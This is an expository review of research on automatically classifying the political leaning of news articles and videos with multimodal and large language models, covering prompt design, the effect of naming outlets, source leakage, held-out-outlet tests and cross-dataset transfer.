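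Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, gave six open models the same videos in up to nine forms, including a transcript, still frames with sound, and a video file. Their main collection was 603 German-language news videos from TikTok. Trained coders had labelled the videos for seven features that depend mainly on words, such as whether the story was negative or about a conflict. Political leaning was not one of the seven, so the study is only indirect evidence about it.

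Macro-F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 when the models received the spoken and on-screen words as text, and from 0.70 to 0.77 when they received a video file. Three models did better with text and three with video. Supplying both rarely helped. Google's Gemma 4 12B, for instance, scored 0.80 with text, 0.75 with frames and sound, and 0.75 with all three. Text and video led to different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either form produced it would have raised macro-F1 by a median of 0.07 over the better form, but the models seldom achieved this gain on their own.

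Frames and sound helped most with identifying the visual set-up, such as whether a journalist is visible, where they raised the average score by 0.36. In a second collection, of English-language videos from the site BitChute, the best input depended on the question. All six models did best with text, alone or combined with video, when identifying videos that targeted or concerned Black people, while five of the six did best with some form of video when identifying those about Jewish people. A test on conflict or hate speech therefore can't show which input is best for detecting political leaning.

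Processing video frames takes much more computing power than processing a title, but a model may not need many frames. Using 32 frames instead of 16 changed the news scores by at most 0.01, and using only four lowered them by up to 0.04. Most of the inputs covered only the first two minutes of a video, which would leave out the last eight minutes of the rent cap video.

Adding a transcript can make a model's answers worse. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) includes a set of 620 clips whose words suggest the wrong answer. Three models that process pictures and text got 61 to 69 percent of these clips right with the sound off and no transcript, but only 13 to 22 percent when they were also given the transcript. The clips were selected because their words mislead, so the drop would be smaller on ordinary videos, but the words in political satire often mislead in the same way.

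### Opponents' clips, irony and misheard words

Political videos often play an opponent's words in order to attack them. An article would put those words in quotation marks and name the speaker, but automatic transcripts usually lack punctuation and may run the opponent's words into the host's. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) asks a language model how confidently it could separate the speakers in a transcript, which lets the researchers identify doubtful cases. Pipal and colleagues tested how well models detect whether anyone other than the journalist can be heard, and found that using frames and sound raised the average score by 0.12 over text. A classifier of political leaning would also need to identify which speaker the video supports.

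Irony causes similar trouble. In the French study by Sosnovik and colleagues, a language model named the topic of each transcript. It gave "public speaking anxiety" as the topic of a humorous clip in which the far-right politician Jordan Bardella mentions being embarrassed to speak to an empty room. The researchers found that such literal readings were especially likely for short clips with few words. When Pipal and colleagues tested six models on sarcasm in 650 sitcom clips, removing the sound lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of them, so some of the evidence of sarcasm was in the voice.

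A transcript also loses much of a speaker's intensity, which comes across in tone of voice, facial expressions and body language, as *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out. The paper cites research in which people rated parliamentary speeches from transcripts and from video. The two sets of ratings agreed on how positive or negative a speech was, but not on how agitated it was. This loss probably matters more for separating left from far left than left from right. Multimodal models don't yet make up for it, since other research cited in the paper found them close to human reliability on laboratory recordings but well short of it on real parliamentary debates.

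Speech recognition also makes mistakes. In the tests by Pipal and colleagues, the models' transcripts of English sitcom clips had median word error rates between 5 and 11 percent. For German news clips the rates were between 37 and 77 percent, measured against a transcript by the speech-recognition program Whisper, which also makes errors. A few wrong words in a long transcript may not matter, but missing the word "not" in a sentence about who will pay for the rent cap can reverse the argument.

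Titles also mislead, because uploaders write them to attract viewers. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) prompts a language model to score a video's ideology from the transcript and to use the title only if the transcript is ambiguous or incomplete. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) instead prompts a model to label videos as liberal, neutral or conservative based on the title and the name of the news source. The source's name may help when a title is vague, such as "Council votes on rent cap", but it also lets the model base its label on the source's reputation.

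## Large language models as raters

A large language model can label articles without any training on labelled examples. The researcher writes a request in plain words, called a prompt, and sends it to the model together with the article. For the report on the rent cap, the prompt could be:

> Give the political leaning of this news article on the US left–right scale. Answer left, center or right, with no explanation. If the article has no political content, answer center.

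This prompt is zero-shot because it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt includes some, such as the headline "Tenants pack city hall to demand rent cap" with the answer left, and "Rent cap will drive out builders, owners warn" with the answer right. The examples are part of the model's input and don't change its weights, as fine-tuning would. The researcher can therefore replace them at any time but has to send them again with every article.

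In a trained classifier, the meaning of left and right comes from the ground-truth labels. When a language model is prompted to rate leaning instead, the meaning comes partly from the prompt's wording and partly from associations formed during the model's original training, which nobody can look up directly. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave no definition of left, right or center, so each model applied the meaning it had absorbed in training.

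The prompt that Ceron and colleagues chose tells the model to consider word choice, agreement with party positions, and what the text emphasizes or omits. It lists "death tax" and "job creators" as right-leaning terms and "estate tax" and "corporate welfare" as left-leaning ones. A British or German article would contain few of these terms. The people who labelled the test articles had received similar instructions, which presumably helped the model match their labels.

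The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Ceron and colleagues tried 14 prompts with five models on their hand-labelled news articles. The macro-F1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, depending on the prompt. Its worst prompt was the best one for Meta's Llama 3.3, which scored 0.72 with it and between 0.51 and 0.54 with ten of the others. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored between 0.68 and 0.73 with every prompt. A score therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and a researcher who uses the prompt with another model has to test it again.

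### Titles, examples and sources

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) measured how much each piece of information in a prompt helps GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and two smaller models label items as liberal, neutral or conservative. Their three collections have different kinds of ground truth. The labels for the YouTube videos are based on who shared them on Twitter. Ad Fontes Media's analysts rated each article in the second collection. The third collection is Baly and colleagues' AllSides data, whose labels mostly reproduce ratings of outlets and writers.

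An algorithm chose the few-shot examples separately for each item. It looked for labelled titles that together covered the item's subject matter, and took the same number from each class. For a title about a Trump video on COVID-19 that Facebook and Twitter had banned, its picks included titles about Twitter removing a Trump post and Facebook labelling posts on vaccines. With the small model Mistral-7B and eight examples, this method beat random selection by 3 to 9 percentage points. The method needs a stock of labelled items, but 500 worked nearly as well as several thousand.

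| What GPT-4o received | YouTube videos | Ad Fontes articles | AllSides articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Title and 12 examples | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| Source only | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Title and source | 64% | 78% | 74% |
| Title, source and 12 examples | 74% | 87% | 87% |

Twelve examples alone raised accuracy by five points in each collection. Naming the source raised it more for the news articles, but the AllSides column gives reason to doubt this gain. GPT-4o reached 88 percent there without seeing any title, and adding the title lowered its accuracy to 74 percent. When the ground truth is the outlet's rating, information in the title about the article itself can only lead the model away from the correct label. Adding the examples brought accuracy back to 87 percent, probably because they showed that the labels depend on the source.

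The Ad Fontes figures are more informative because people had judged those articles individually. Even so, the source alone gave 80 percent, and the title and twelve examples together added only seven points. The source helped less on YouTube, presumably because many channels are small and GPT-4o had little information about them.

Two other additions lowered accuracy. When Haroon and colleagues supplied the videos' thumbnails along with the titles, accuracy fell from 64 to 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. They suggest that the thumbnails mislead the model, but GPT-4o may also have handled the combined input badly, and they say more experiments are needed. Telling the model to reason step by step lowered accuracy slightly, to 62 percent.

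A specialist also labelled 561 of the videos by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 79 percent of them. This rate of agreement is higher than any of the model's scores against the sharing labels, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in those labels.

### Context or answer

Many titles received a different label when the prompt named the channel. GPT-4o rated "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" as neutral when the prompt named no source and as liberal when it named CNN. An interview with a transgender psychologist about people who de-transition went from neutral to conservative when the prompt named Newsmax, a conservative channel. Naming Newsmax also changed the label for "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" from liberal to conservative.

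Such changes can be improvements. The Young Turks, a left-wing channel, posted a video called "Trump Supporter: Too Much Diversity Will Kill America". GPT-4o labelled it conservative from the title alone and liberal when also given the channel's name. Viewers who know the channel would expect it to attack the opinion in the title, so the name adds useful context. But adding the name Fox News also changed the label for "The yule log Christmas tradition" to conservative, and adding the Daily Mail's name did the same for an explanation of snow in Britain. Neither title has any political content, so these labels came from the outlets' names.

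In a test on 1,000 political videos from news channels, telling GPT-4o the channel's name raised the share of liberal videos it labelled correctly from 54 to 70 percent. This gain is hard to interpret because the labels it was scored against are based on sharing, so they also reflect a channel's regular audience.

Items that lean differently from their source are a better test. Haroon and colleagues found 21 YouTube videos from conservative sources that had a liberal or neutral label. GPT-4o labelled 45 percent of them correctly from the title. When given the source, it got none right, with or without the title. For 40 neutral or conservative videos from liberal sources, accuracy was 63 percent from the title and 66 percent from the title and source. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the name of a conservative outlet can determine GPT-4o's label.

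In the same test on the AllSides data, GPT-4o correctly labelled all 98 articles that supposedly differed from their liberal source, even though it used only the source's name. This may be because AllSides moved these outlets from center to left after Baly and colleagues collected the articles.

In one experiment, human coders relied on party names when they judged political statements. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) builds on that experiment and argues that language models will do the same, since a party's name is one of the most informative words in a statement. The effect may extend beyond politics. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models evaluate a text when the prompt attributes it to a person of a certain nationality or to another language model.

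Whether to name the source in the prompt depends on what the label is for. The name is fair evidence of how viewers will understand an ambiguous title. But if the labels will be used to describe the outlet, naming it makes the reasoning circular, because the outlet's reputation can influence the labels. Leaving the name out may not prevent this, because the model can still recognize the outlet from the text, as trained classifiers can.

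### Rating a site from its web address

Hernandes gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The model could place each site on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, or decline if it was unsure. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. It put only one site at the opposite extreme from where Media Bias/Fact Check had placed it.

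But GPT-4 rated only 1,975 of the sites, about a third. It left sites unrated more often when they were obscure or when Media Bias/Fact Check placed them near the center, so the rated sites are a more polarized set than the full list. When Hernandes asked again about 50 of the unrated sites and requested reasons, the model rated two and gave a lack of information as the reason for the rest.

The correlation also depends heavily on the difference between left and right sites. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation with the original ratings of only 0.12 among sites that Media Bias/Fact Check puts on the left, and 0.43 among those it puts on the right. Hernandes also measured how well the ratings separate sites near the center from more partisan ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.77 for the sites GPT-4 had rated and 0.54 for the whole list.

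A language model given only a web address has to rely on the outlet's reputation, and an outlet can have conflicting reputations. GPT-4 placed The Economist on the center-right, while Media Bias/Fact Check places it in the center, and AllSides and Ad Fontes Media place it slightly to the left. Rating outlets by web address works best for well-known partisan sites, whose existing ratings researchers can most easily look up.

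### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector, the University of Pennsylvania tool that Wang and colleagues presented, instead tries to keep the publisher's identity from the model. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool produces its labels. Five times a day, the system saves the homepages of its publishers, which numbered ten at first and 21 from May 2025. It collects the most prominent articles and removes advertisements, stock phrases, and mentions of the publisher that aren't part of the story. The system then gives each article to GPT-4o separately.

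Haider and colleagues define lean as how closely an article fits the positions and priorities of one party or the other, openly or by implication. GPT-4o first writes a short analysis and then gives a score from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). The researchers expect the analysis to improve the scoring, because the model can use its written reasoning when it produces the number. People can also check the analysis.

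An article can receive a score without mentioning a party, because alignment can be implicit. GPT-4o tends to rate articles that support social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even if they neither endorse nor criticize a party. A report that favored the rent cap would probably score below zero, though not necessarily on Budak and colleagues' scale.

To check the labels, Haider and colleagues selected 50 articles spread evenly over the ranges of lean and tone. Three doctoral students in communication read each article, then GPT-4o's analysis of its lean, and recorded how far they agreed. After that they saw the score and could enter a different one. The responses to the analysis were as follows:

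| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Agree | 73.3% |
| Somewhat agree | 12.7% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 3.3% |
| Somewhat disagree | 6.0% |
| Disagree | 4.7% |

Haider and colleagues give two reasons for not following the usual procedure of collecting the students' own scores first and comparing them with the model's. First, even people with similar backgrounds often disagree about an article's lean, so a mismatch would not show that the model was wrong. Second, visitors to the tool's website see a finished label and decide whether it makes sense, so the check should measure whether readers find the label reasonable.

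Haider and colleagues concede that seeing the model's answer first can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion, and that independent labelling would have been more rigorous. Suppose GPT-4o scored the rent report −2 and justified this by pointing to the phrase "working families". A student who would have chosen 0 might find −2 defensible, and so might one who would have chosen −4. Both would count as agreeing, although their own scores would have been four points apart. The 73 percent therefore measures how often readers accept the model's analysis, and is much weaker evidence of how often they would have reached the same score.

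One student noticed "things that had nothing to do with politics getting a non-zero lean". In a feed full of sports and lifestyle articles, these small scores could add up.

### A comparison with independent ratings

For television, some of the same researchers did collect independent ratings. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, GPT-4o scored transcript segments of about 800 words from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained research assistants rated 250 of the segments. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's scores. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, averaged 0.87 between the model and a person and 0.88 between two people.

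This supports GPT-4o as a rater much more strongly than the check on 50 articles does. But the researchers chose the segments to cover nearly the whole range of the model's scores, so strongly partisan segments make up a larger share of the sample than of ordinary news. These are the easiest to tell apart, and including many of them raises a correlation. On segments that people had sorted into liberal, neutral and conservative for an earlier study, the model's macro-F1 was 0.78.

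The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o was recalling the broadcasts from its training data. Its agreement with the human raters was no lower for segments aired after its training data ended on October 1, 2023, so memory of the broadcasts does not explain the result. The model could still have recognised a familiar program from the hosts' names.

Scoring all 3.5 million segments with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so the researchers used it to score 86,131 of them and trained a small neural network on half of these to predict GPT-4o's scores. The network's predictions correlated with the human ratings as closely as GPT-4o's scores did. However, the network would also learn any systematic error in GPT-4o's scores and repeat it across the whole collection.

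### Newer models on the same articles

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine models available by the end of 2025. They gave each model a few solved examples and the title and text of 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' AllSides data, divided equally among left, center and right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 48.0 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 47.5 percent. The weakest model, Ministral 3, scored 33.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

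These models read whole articles, but the best of them did no better than GPT-4o had done from AllSides titles alone. Most of the commercial models' errors were articles they wrongly labelled center. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this may result from safety training, which teaches models to be cautious on sensitive subjects. Another possible explanation is that the labels follow the outlet's rating, so a model is marked wrong when it labels a left-rated outlet's neutral report center.

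Results on articles that people had labelled individually support both explanations. Five models achieved macro-F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.74 with Ceron and colleagues' best prompt, compared with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Kennedy and colleagues' test. The articles and prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the AllSides labels account for many of the apparent errors. The preference for the middle remained, however. Google's Gemma 4 labelled roughly 1,770 of the 2,923 articles neutral, while people labelled 1,148 neutral. It found only half of the left-leaning articles and about two thirds of the right-leaning ones.

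Models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Kennedy and colleagues found that most of the commercial models largely agreed with one another, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 agreed less with them and with each other. A researcher who switched from Llama to Qwen would get nearly the same accuracy but a noticeably different set of labels. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is correct, since several models may share a tendency to answer "center".

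Chandra and colleagues collected about 22,000 articles on Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Palestine from the BBC and the Guardian for one of the few tests on British news. DeepSeek-V3 consistently rated the coverage further left than Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a BERT classifier, which both rated it closer to the center. All three are older systems. The prompt did not define the labels, so the gap may mean that the models detected different slants in the articles, or only that they drew the line between left and center in different places.

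### A model's own politics

Language models often give left-of-center answers to political questionnaires, and their training data may be part of the reason. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three families of open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed. This correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' answers.

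A model's political leaning is also hard to measure. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They varied the wording, language, answer format and order of the options across 300 versions. Most models scored as libertarian left on average, but their scores shifted considerably with these changes. The smallest models scored near the center, which may only show that they answered with little regard to the content, because random answers average out to the middle.

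A model with left-wing associations might treat left-wing articles as neutral and score everything too far right. Such a shift would leave the order of outlets unchanged, but it could change other conclusions, such as how far each outlet is from the center. According to *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Fox News had an average score of 74.9 from 2017 to 2020 and MSNBC had 34.3, which put Fox 24.9 points from the neutral score of 50 and MSNBC 15.7. If every score were 4.6 points too high, the two channels would actually have been equally far from the center.

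The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on part of their data with four other models: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. The models differed in how widely they spread their scores and in political orientation, in line with earlier research that had found Grok conservative and Gemini closer to neutral. Yet all four agreed with the human raters about as well as GPT-4o did and placed Fox further from neutral than MSNBC. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* thus gives good evidence that the comparison between the channels does not depend on one model's politics. It can't exclude an error that all five models share, and the researchers acknowledge that their human raters might have a liberal bias too.

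Differences in orientation can still change individual labels. The television study counts scores below 40 as liberal and scores from 40 to 60 as neutral. If one model scores a segment 42 and another consistently scores five points further left, the segment counts as neutral under the first model's score and liberal under the second's. A study that reports the share of liberal segments would get different results from the two models, even if they ranked every segment in the same order.

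Another way to study the effect is to give one model different political roles. Debevc and colleagues did this for hate-speech detection and sentiment classification. In the hate-speech task, the roles had modest effects compared with those of the model's size and the group the text was about. In the sentiment task, the models agreed best with the ground truth when they had no role or a centrist one. The effects could be larger for political leaning, because a left-wing or right-wing role relates directly to what the model is labelling.

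## Whether the classifier recognises the politics or the outlet

In most datasets, nearly all of an outlet's articles carry the same label. In the AllSides collection of Baly and colleagues, about 97 percent do. A classifier can therefore score well by identifying an article's publisher, whatever the article argues, a problem called source leakage.

Suppose a left-rated newspaper writes "Mr. Ortiz", its right-rated rival writes "Ortiz", and the classifier learns to treat courtesy titles as evidence of a left leaning. It will do well on other articles from these two papers, but it will probably mislabel a guest column attacking a rent cap in the left-rated paper, as well as articles from right-leaning papers elsewhere that use courtesy titles.

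How researchers divide their data determines whether a test can show that a classifier is recognising the outlet rather than the politics. A random split puts articles from the same outlet in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier can score well by recognising the outlet. A held-out-outlet split tests the classifier only on outlets that are absent from the training set, so memorising a house style doesn't help.

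### One test set, two training sets

Baly and colleagues built both kinds of split around the same test set, which contains 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. For the random split, they added the other 5,470 articles from those outlets to the training and validation data. For the held-out-outlet split, they discarded those articles, trained on 46 other outlets and used another 15 for validation. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text word by word.

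| Classifier | Accuracy, outlets in training | Accuracy, outlets unseen | Macro-F1, outlets in training | Macro-F1, outlets unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest class | 41.7% | 41.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 66.2% | 32.3% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Both accuracy columns are for the same 1,200 articles, so the drop can't come from a harder test. The random split also supplied about 17 percent more training articles, but that can hardly account for a 43-point difference. On unseen outlets, BERT matched the ground-truth label less often than a program that gives every article the same label. BERT's macro-F1 was still higher, because such a program never predicts two of the three classes.

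The LSTM's score fell by 34 points on unseen sources, and BERT's fell further. Baly and colleagues cite earlier research on propaganda detection in which more powerful models also lost more on unseen sources. A more capable model can learn more about an outlet's house style as well as more about politics.

In another experiment, Baly and colleagues trained BERT to name the publisher of an article. It picked the right one of 73 outlets 80.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.2 percent for always naming the most frequent outlet. A program that identified publishers this well and then looked up that outlet's usual political label would be right on at least 77 percent of articles. This minimum counts every wrong guess and every article with an unusual label as an error. It is close to BERT's 79.8 percent on familiar outlets, although the test articles differ. This doesn't prove that BERT worked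 this way, but a program could score about that high without any knowledge of politics.

The researchers had already deleted the names of authors and outlets, so BERT must have used other clues. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset whose real and fake articles come from different publishers, helps explain why cleaning fails. After source tags, other metadata and duplicates were removed, the remaining clues were spread across the text, so there was no short list of words to delete. According to the audit, a larger model or more data of the same kind won't correct the inflated score, so researchers have to change the data or the test.

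It is clearer that accuracy drops than by how much. The test set has only 12 outlets, so getting one whole outlet right or wrong changes accuracy by 8 points, and Baly and colleagues trained each classifier only once.

### Discouraging recognition of the outlet

Baly and colleagues tried two remedies. One, called adversarial adaptation, adds a second classifier that predicts the publisher. Both classifiers use the same vector, which BERT calculates from the article. Training adjusts BERT to lower this quantity:

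loss = leaning loss − λ × publisher loss

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when BERT's vectors make the publisher harder to identify. The publisher classifier is meanwhile trained to identify the publisher as accurately as possible, so BERT can't lower the loss just because that classifier is weak. λ sets how much the publisher term counts, and 0.7 worked best.

Take the report on the rent cap, with the ground-truth label left. If its vector preserves the newspaper's house style, the program might give a probability of 0.72 to left and 0.80 to the right newspaper. The losses are 0.33 and 0.22, for a total of about 0.2. Without the house style, the probability of left might fall to 0.55 and that of the newspaper to 1 in 73, a blind guess. The losses are then 0.60 and 4.29:

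loss = 0.60 − 0.7 × 4.29 = −2.4

Training therefore favors the vector without the house style, even though the leaning is harder to predict from that vector. The penalty may also remove some political evidence, because an outlet's politics helps identify the outlet.

The other remedy is triplet loss, the kind of three-article comparison used in POLITICS. Baly and colleagues apply it to articles on the same topic before they fine-tune the classifier:

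loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε)

Here a, p and n are the articles' vectors, D is distance and ε is the margin. As in POLITICS, p has the same label as a but comes from a different outlet. The choice of n differs from POLITICS, as n has a different label from a but comes from the same outlet.

Let a be the newspaper's left-labelled report on the rent cap, p a left-labelled report from a website, and n the newspaper's right-labelled guest column against the cap. Because a and n share a house style, they may start only 0.4 apart, while p is 0.9 from a. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5, or 1.0. It reaches zero only when n is at least 0.5 farther from a than p is, which BERT can't achieve by grouping articles by house style.

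Both remedies raised accuracy on the unseen outlets:

| Training | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial adaptation | 40.6% | 46.2% |
| Triplet loss | 46.4% | 51.4% |

With triplet loss, BERT did better than always choosing the most common class, but it still mislabelled almost half the articles. The worst mistakes, swapping left and right, fell more sharply, from about 27 percent of articles to about 2 percent. These percentages are calculated by subtracting the share of wrong labels from the mean error that Baly and colleagues report, which counts confusing center with either side as 1 and confusing left with right as 2. The reported errors may be unreliable, because one of them, for a different version of the classifier, is impossibly low for its accuracy.

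In the triplets, a and n come from the same outlet but have different labels, so at least one of them must differ from the outlet's own label. The collection has only 1,080 such articles. If all 35,017 triplets follow this rule, each of these articles appears in more than 30 of them on average. Many of these articles are probably opinion columns or date from before a rating change, so BERT may have learned partly to distinguish columns from news reports, or one period from another.

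### Why followers' biographies help

Information about each outlet's audience raised accuracy further. For each outlet, Baly and colleagues collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 Twitter followers, converted them to vectors, and gave the classifier the average vector along with the article. They also tried the outlet's Wikipedia page.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on unseen outlets |
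|---|---|
| Article, with triplet loss | 51.4% |
| Wikipedia page only | 41.9% |
| Wikipedia page and article, with triplet loss | 49.8% |
| Followers' biographies only | 62.7% |
| Biographies and article, no remedy | 63.1% |
| Biographies and article, with triplet loss | 72.0% |

A classifier that used only the followers' biographies did better than any that used only the article. But every article from an outlet comes with the same average biography, so this information describes the outlet's audience and can't separate a left-leaning article from a right-leaning one in the same newspaper. If followers of right-rated outlets in the training set often call themselves conservative, the classifier can apply that pattern to a new outlet whose followers do the same.

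This works well in the test because the ground-truth labels mostly follow the outlet. The 72.0 percent accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence that followers and articles together can predict the rating of an unfamiliar outlet, but much weaker evidence that the classifier can detect politics in a text. Adding the article raised accuracy by nine points over the followers' biographies alone, but without triplet loss the article added almost nothing.

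### Other tests on unseen outlets

Kamal, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*, repeated the comparison on a larger release of the same data, with 389 outlets. BERT's accuracy was 74.9 percent with a random split and 51.6 percent on unseen outlets, which they chose at random. This 23-point drop is about half the drop Baly and colleagues found. Kamal and colleagues credit better tuning for their higher score on unseen outlets, but they also tested on different outlets, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

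Adding each outlet's Wikipedia page raised accuracy on unseen outlets to 68.5 percent, and adding word associations learned from US presidential debates raised it to 73 percent. Kamal and colleagues describe this as reducing the model's bias towards familiar outlets. But a Wikipedia page describes the outlet, and often its politics, so much of the gain has the same explanation as the gain from followers' biographies. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the same additions instead lowered accuracy from 49.7 to 32.3 percent.

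Simpler classifiers show a drop too. In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on counts of neighbouring word pairs in articles from one liberal and one conservative site at a time. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier correctly ranks a random article from one side against a random article from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.92 or 0.93 within a pair of sites, such as Salon and Townhall, but between 0.70 and 0.73 when they trained on one pair and tested on another. Some political language carried over between pairs, but much of what the classifiers had learned did not.

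Yan and colleagues considered two explanations for poor transfer between sources. The classifier might be memorising details of one source instead of learning a more general pattern, or the sources might really express partisanship differently. To test these, they added labelled speeches from Congress to the training articles from Salon and Townhall. If the speeches and articles shared a pattern, the extra data should at least have done no harm. The speeches never helped, and they lowered the score once the training set included a tenth or more of the available articles. Yan and colleagues conclude that learning to recognise Salon's writing is a different task from learning to recognise a Democrat's speech. If so, better training methods alone will not produce a classifier that works on every source.

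The neural network that Nunez Martinez and colleagues trained on eight outlets, with F1 scores above 0.9, also gave odd results on new ones. They applied it to about 1,500 articles each from CNN and Fox News. In nine of ten three-month periods, it labelled more CNN articles right than left. Nobody had labelled these articles by hand, so the number of mistakes is unknown, but CNN's reputation makes this result implausible. Their more transparent model, which ignores house style and considers only attitudes towards nouns, labelled even fewer CNN articles left in most periods, so ignoring house style is evidently not enough to recognise politics.

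All of these tests depend on outlet ratings. *POLOR* (Jararweh and Mueen, 2024) instead used human labels to test classifiers on unseen outlets. The training set was 263 articles about two US criminal cases, labelled with the ratings of their seven outlets. The test set was 39 opinion articles from three other outlets. Three workers labelled each paragraph without knowing its source, and each article took its majority label. Ordinary BERT classified 62 percent of the articles correctly, and a version trained with several comparisons between sentences from different outlets reached 74 percent. This is a more convincing test of whether a classifier detects politics in the text, but it is tiny and covers only two cases. The 12-point gain amounts to about five articles.

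Recent studies hold out outlets in stricter or more varied ways. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), on the related task of detecting propaganda, splits mainstream outlets between training and testing in separate ways based on source, political leaning and credibility. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, made a new held-out-outlet split of Baly and colleagues' data and kept the test outlets out of both fine-tuning and an earlier stage of further training on news. They call their results on this data exploratory because they had used the test labels to choose the training settings. Other researchers could usefully report when they do this, since a held-out outlet becomes a less reliable test each time it is used to choose between versions of a model.

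Chatterjee and Bauer also held out political subjects, using tweets labelled left, center or right on twelve aspects of politics. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.51 with a random split and 0.28 on subjects missing from training. It gave the opposite label to 33 percent of left and right tweets in the random split and to 62 percent on the unseen subjects. Holding out the outlet therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on a new controversy.

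A large language model may have been trained on an outlet's articles even when the prompt doesn't name the outlet. Ceron and colleagues matched 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets to the web addresses in collections of text used to train language models. In one collection, RefinedWeb, 1.34 percent of documents came from the left-leaning outlets and 0.22 percent from the right-leaning ones.

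### From one dataset to another

Volf and Simko tested a bigger change, from one dataset to another. Their 12 datasets include news articles, politicians' tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. They took the four models that they had fine-tuned on one dataset at a time and tested them on the remaining datasets as well. The table gives average F1 scores:

| Model | Three classes, same dataset | Three classes, other datasets | Two classes, same dataset | Two classes, other datasets |
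|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.379 | 0.861 | 0.492 |
| RoBERTa | 0.746 | 0.361 | 0.872 | 0.519 |
| DeBERTa | 0.735 | 0.389 | 0.809 | 0.494 |
| POLITICS | 0.811 | 0.464 | 0.880 | 0.628 |

Guessing scores about 0.33 with three classes and 0.5 with two, so the first three models were barely useful outside their own dataset. Public classifiers also scored poorly on other datasets. One trained on statements by GPT-4 scored 0.82 on those statements and 0.17 on Baly and colleagues' articles.

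Varied training data helped. Volf and Simko next trained on nine of ten datasets, leaving out each in turn, with about 10,000 texts from each of the larger ones. The POLITICS model averaged 0.849 on the datasets it had trained on and 0.641 on the one left out. The left-out average was 0.74 for the five datasets with only left and right classes and 0.54 for the five that also had a center class.

Even these figures may be too high for entirely new material. Volf and Simko used texts from the left-out dataset to decide which version of each model to keep, and someone with no labelled examples of the new material couldn't do that. Several of the news datasets also take their labels from AllSides and probably share outlets, so leaving out one dataset may still leave many of its outlets in the training data.

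However, source leakage can't explain the whole drop, because the datasets also differ in type of text, length, period and what their labels mean. A model trained on politicians' tweets may fail on news reports just because reporters don't write like politicians. The experiment by Baly and colleagues isolates the effect of the outlet much better, while Volf and Simko's results are closer to what happens when someone downloads a classifier and applies it to their own texts.

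### Podcasts and Qbias

Volf and Simko finally trained models on all ten datasets and tested them on unused texts from each. Accuracy for the larger of the two, DeBERTa V3 large, varied widely:

| Test texts | Average length in words | Basis of the label | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast descriptions | 101 | Show | 2 | 99.8% |
| Baly and colleagues' articles | 1,084 | AllSides | 3 | 89.0% |
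| Short statements by GPT-4 | 11 | GPT-4 | 3 | 87.0% |
| Politicians' tweets | 18 | Author's party | 2 | 82.1% |
| Qbias news texts | 66 | AllSides | 3 | 58.0% |

Source leakage is an obvious explanation for the podcast score. Every episode takes its show's label, and Volf and Simko didn't separate the training and test sets by show, so descriptions from one show could appear in both. These descriptions often repeat the host's name or a slogan.

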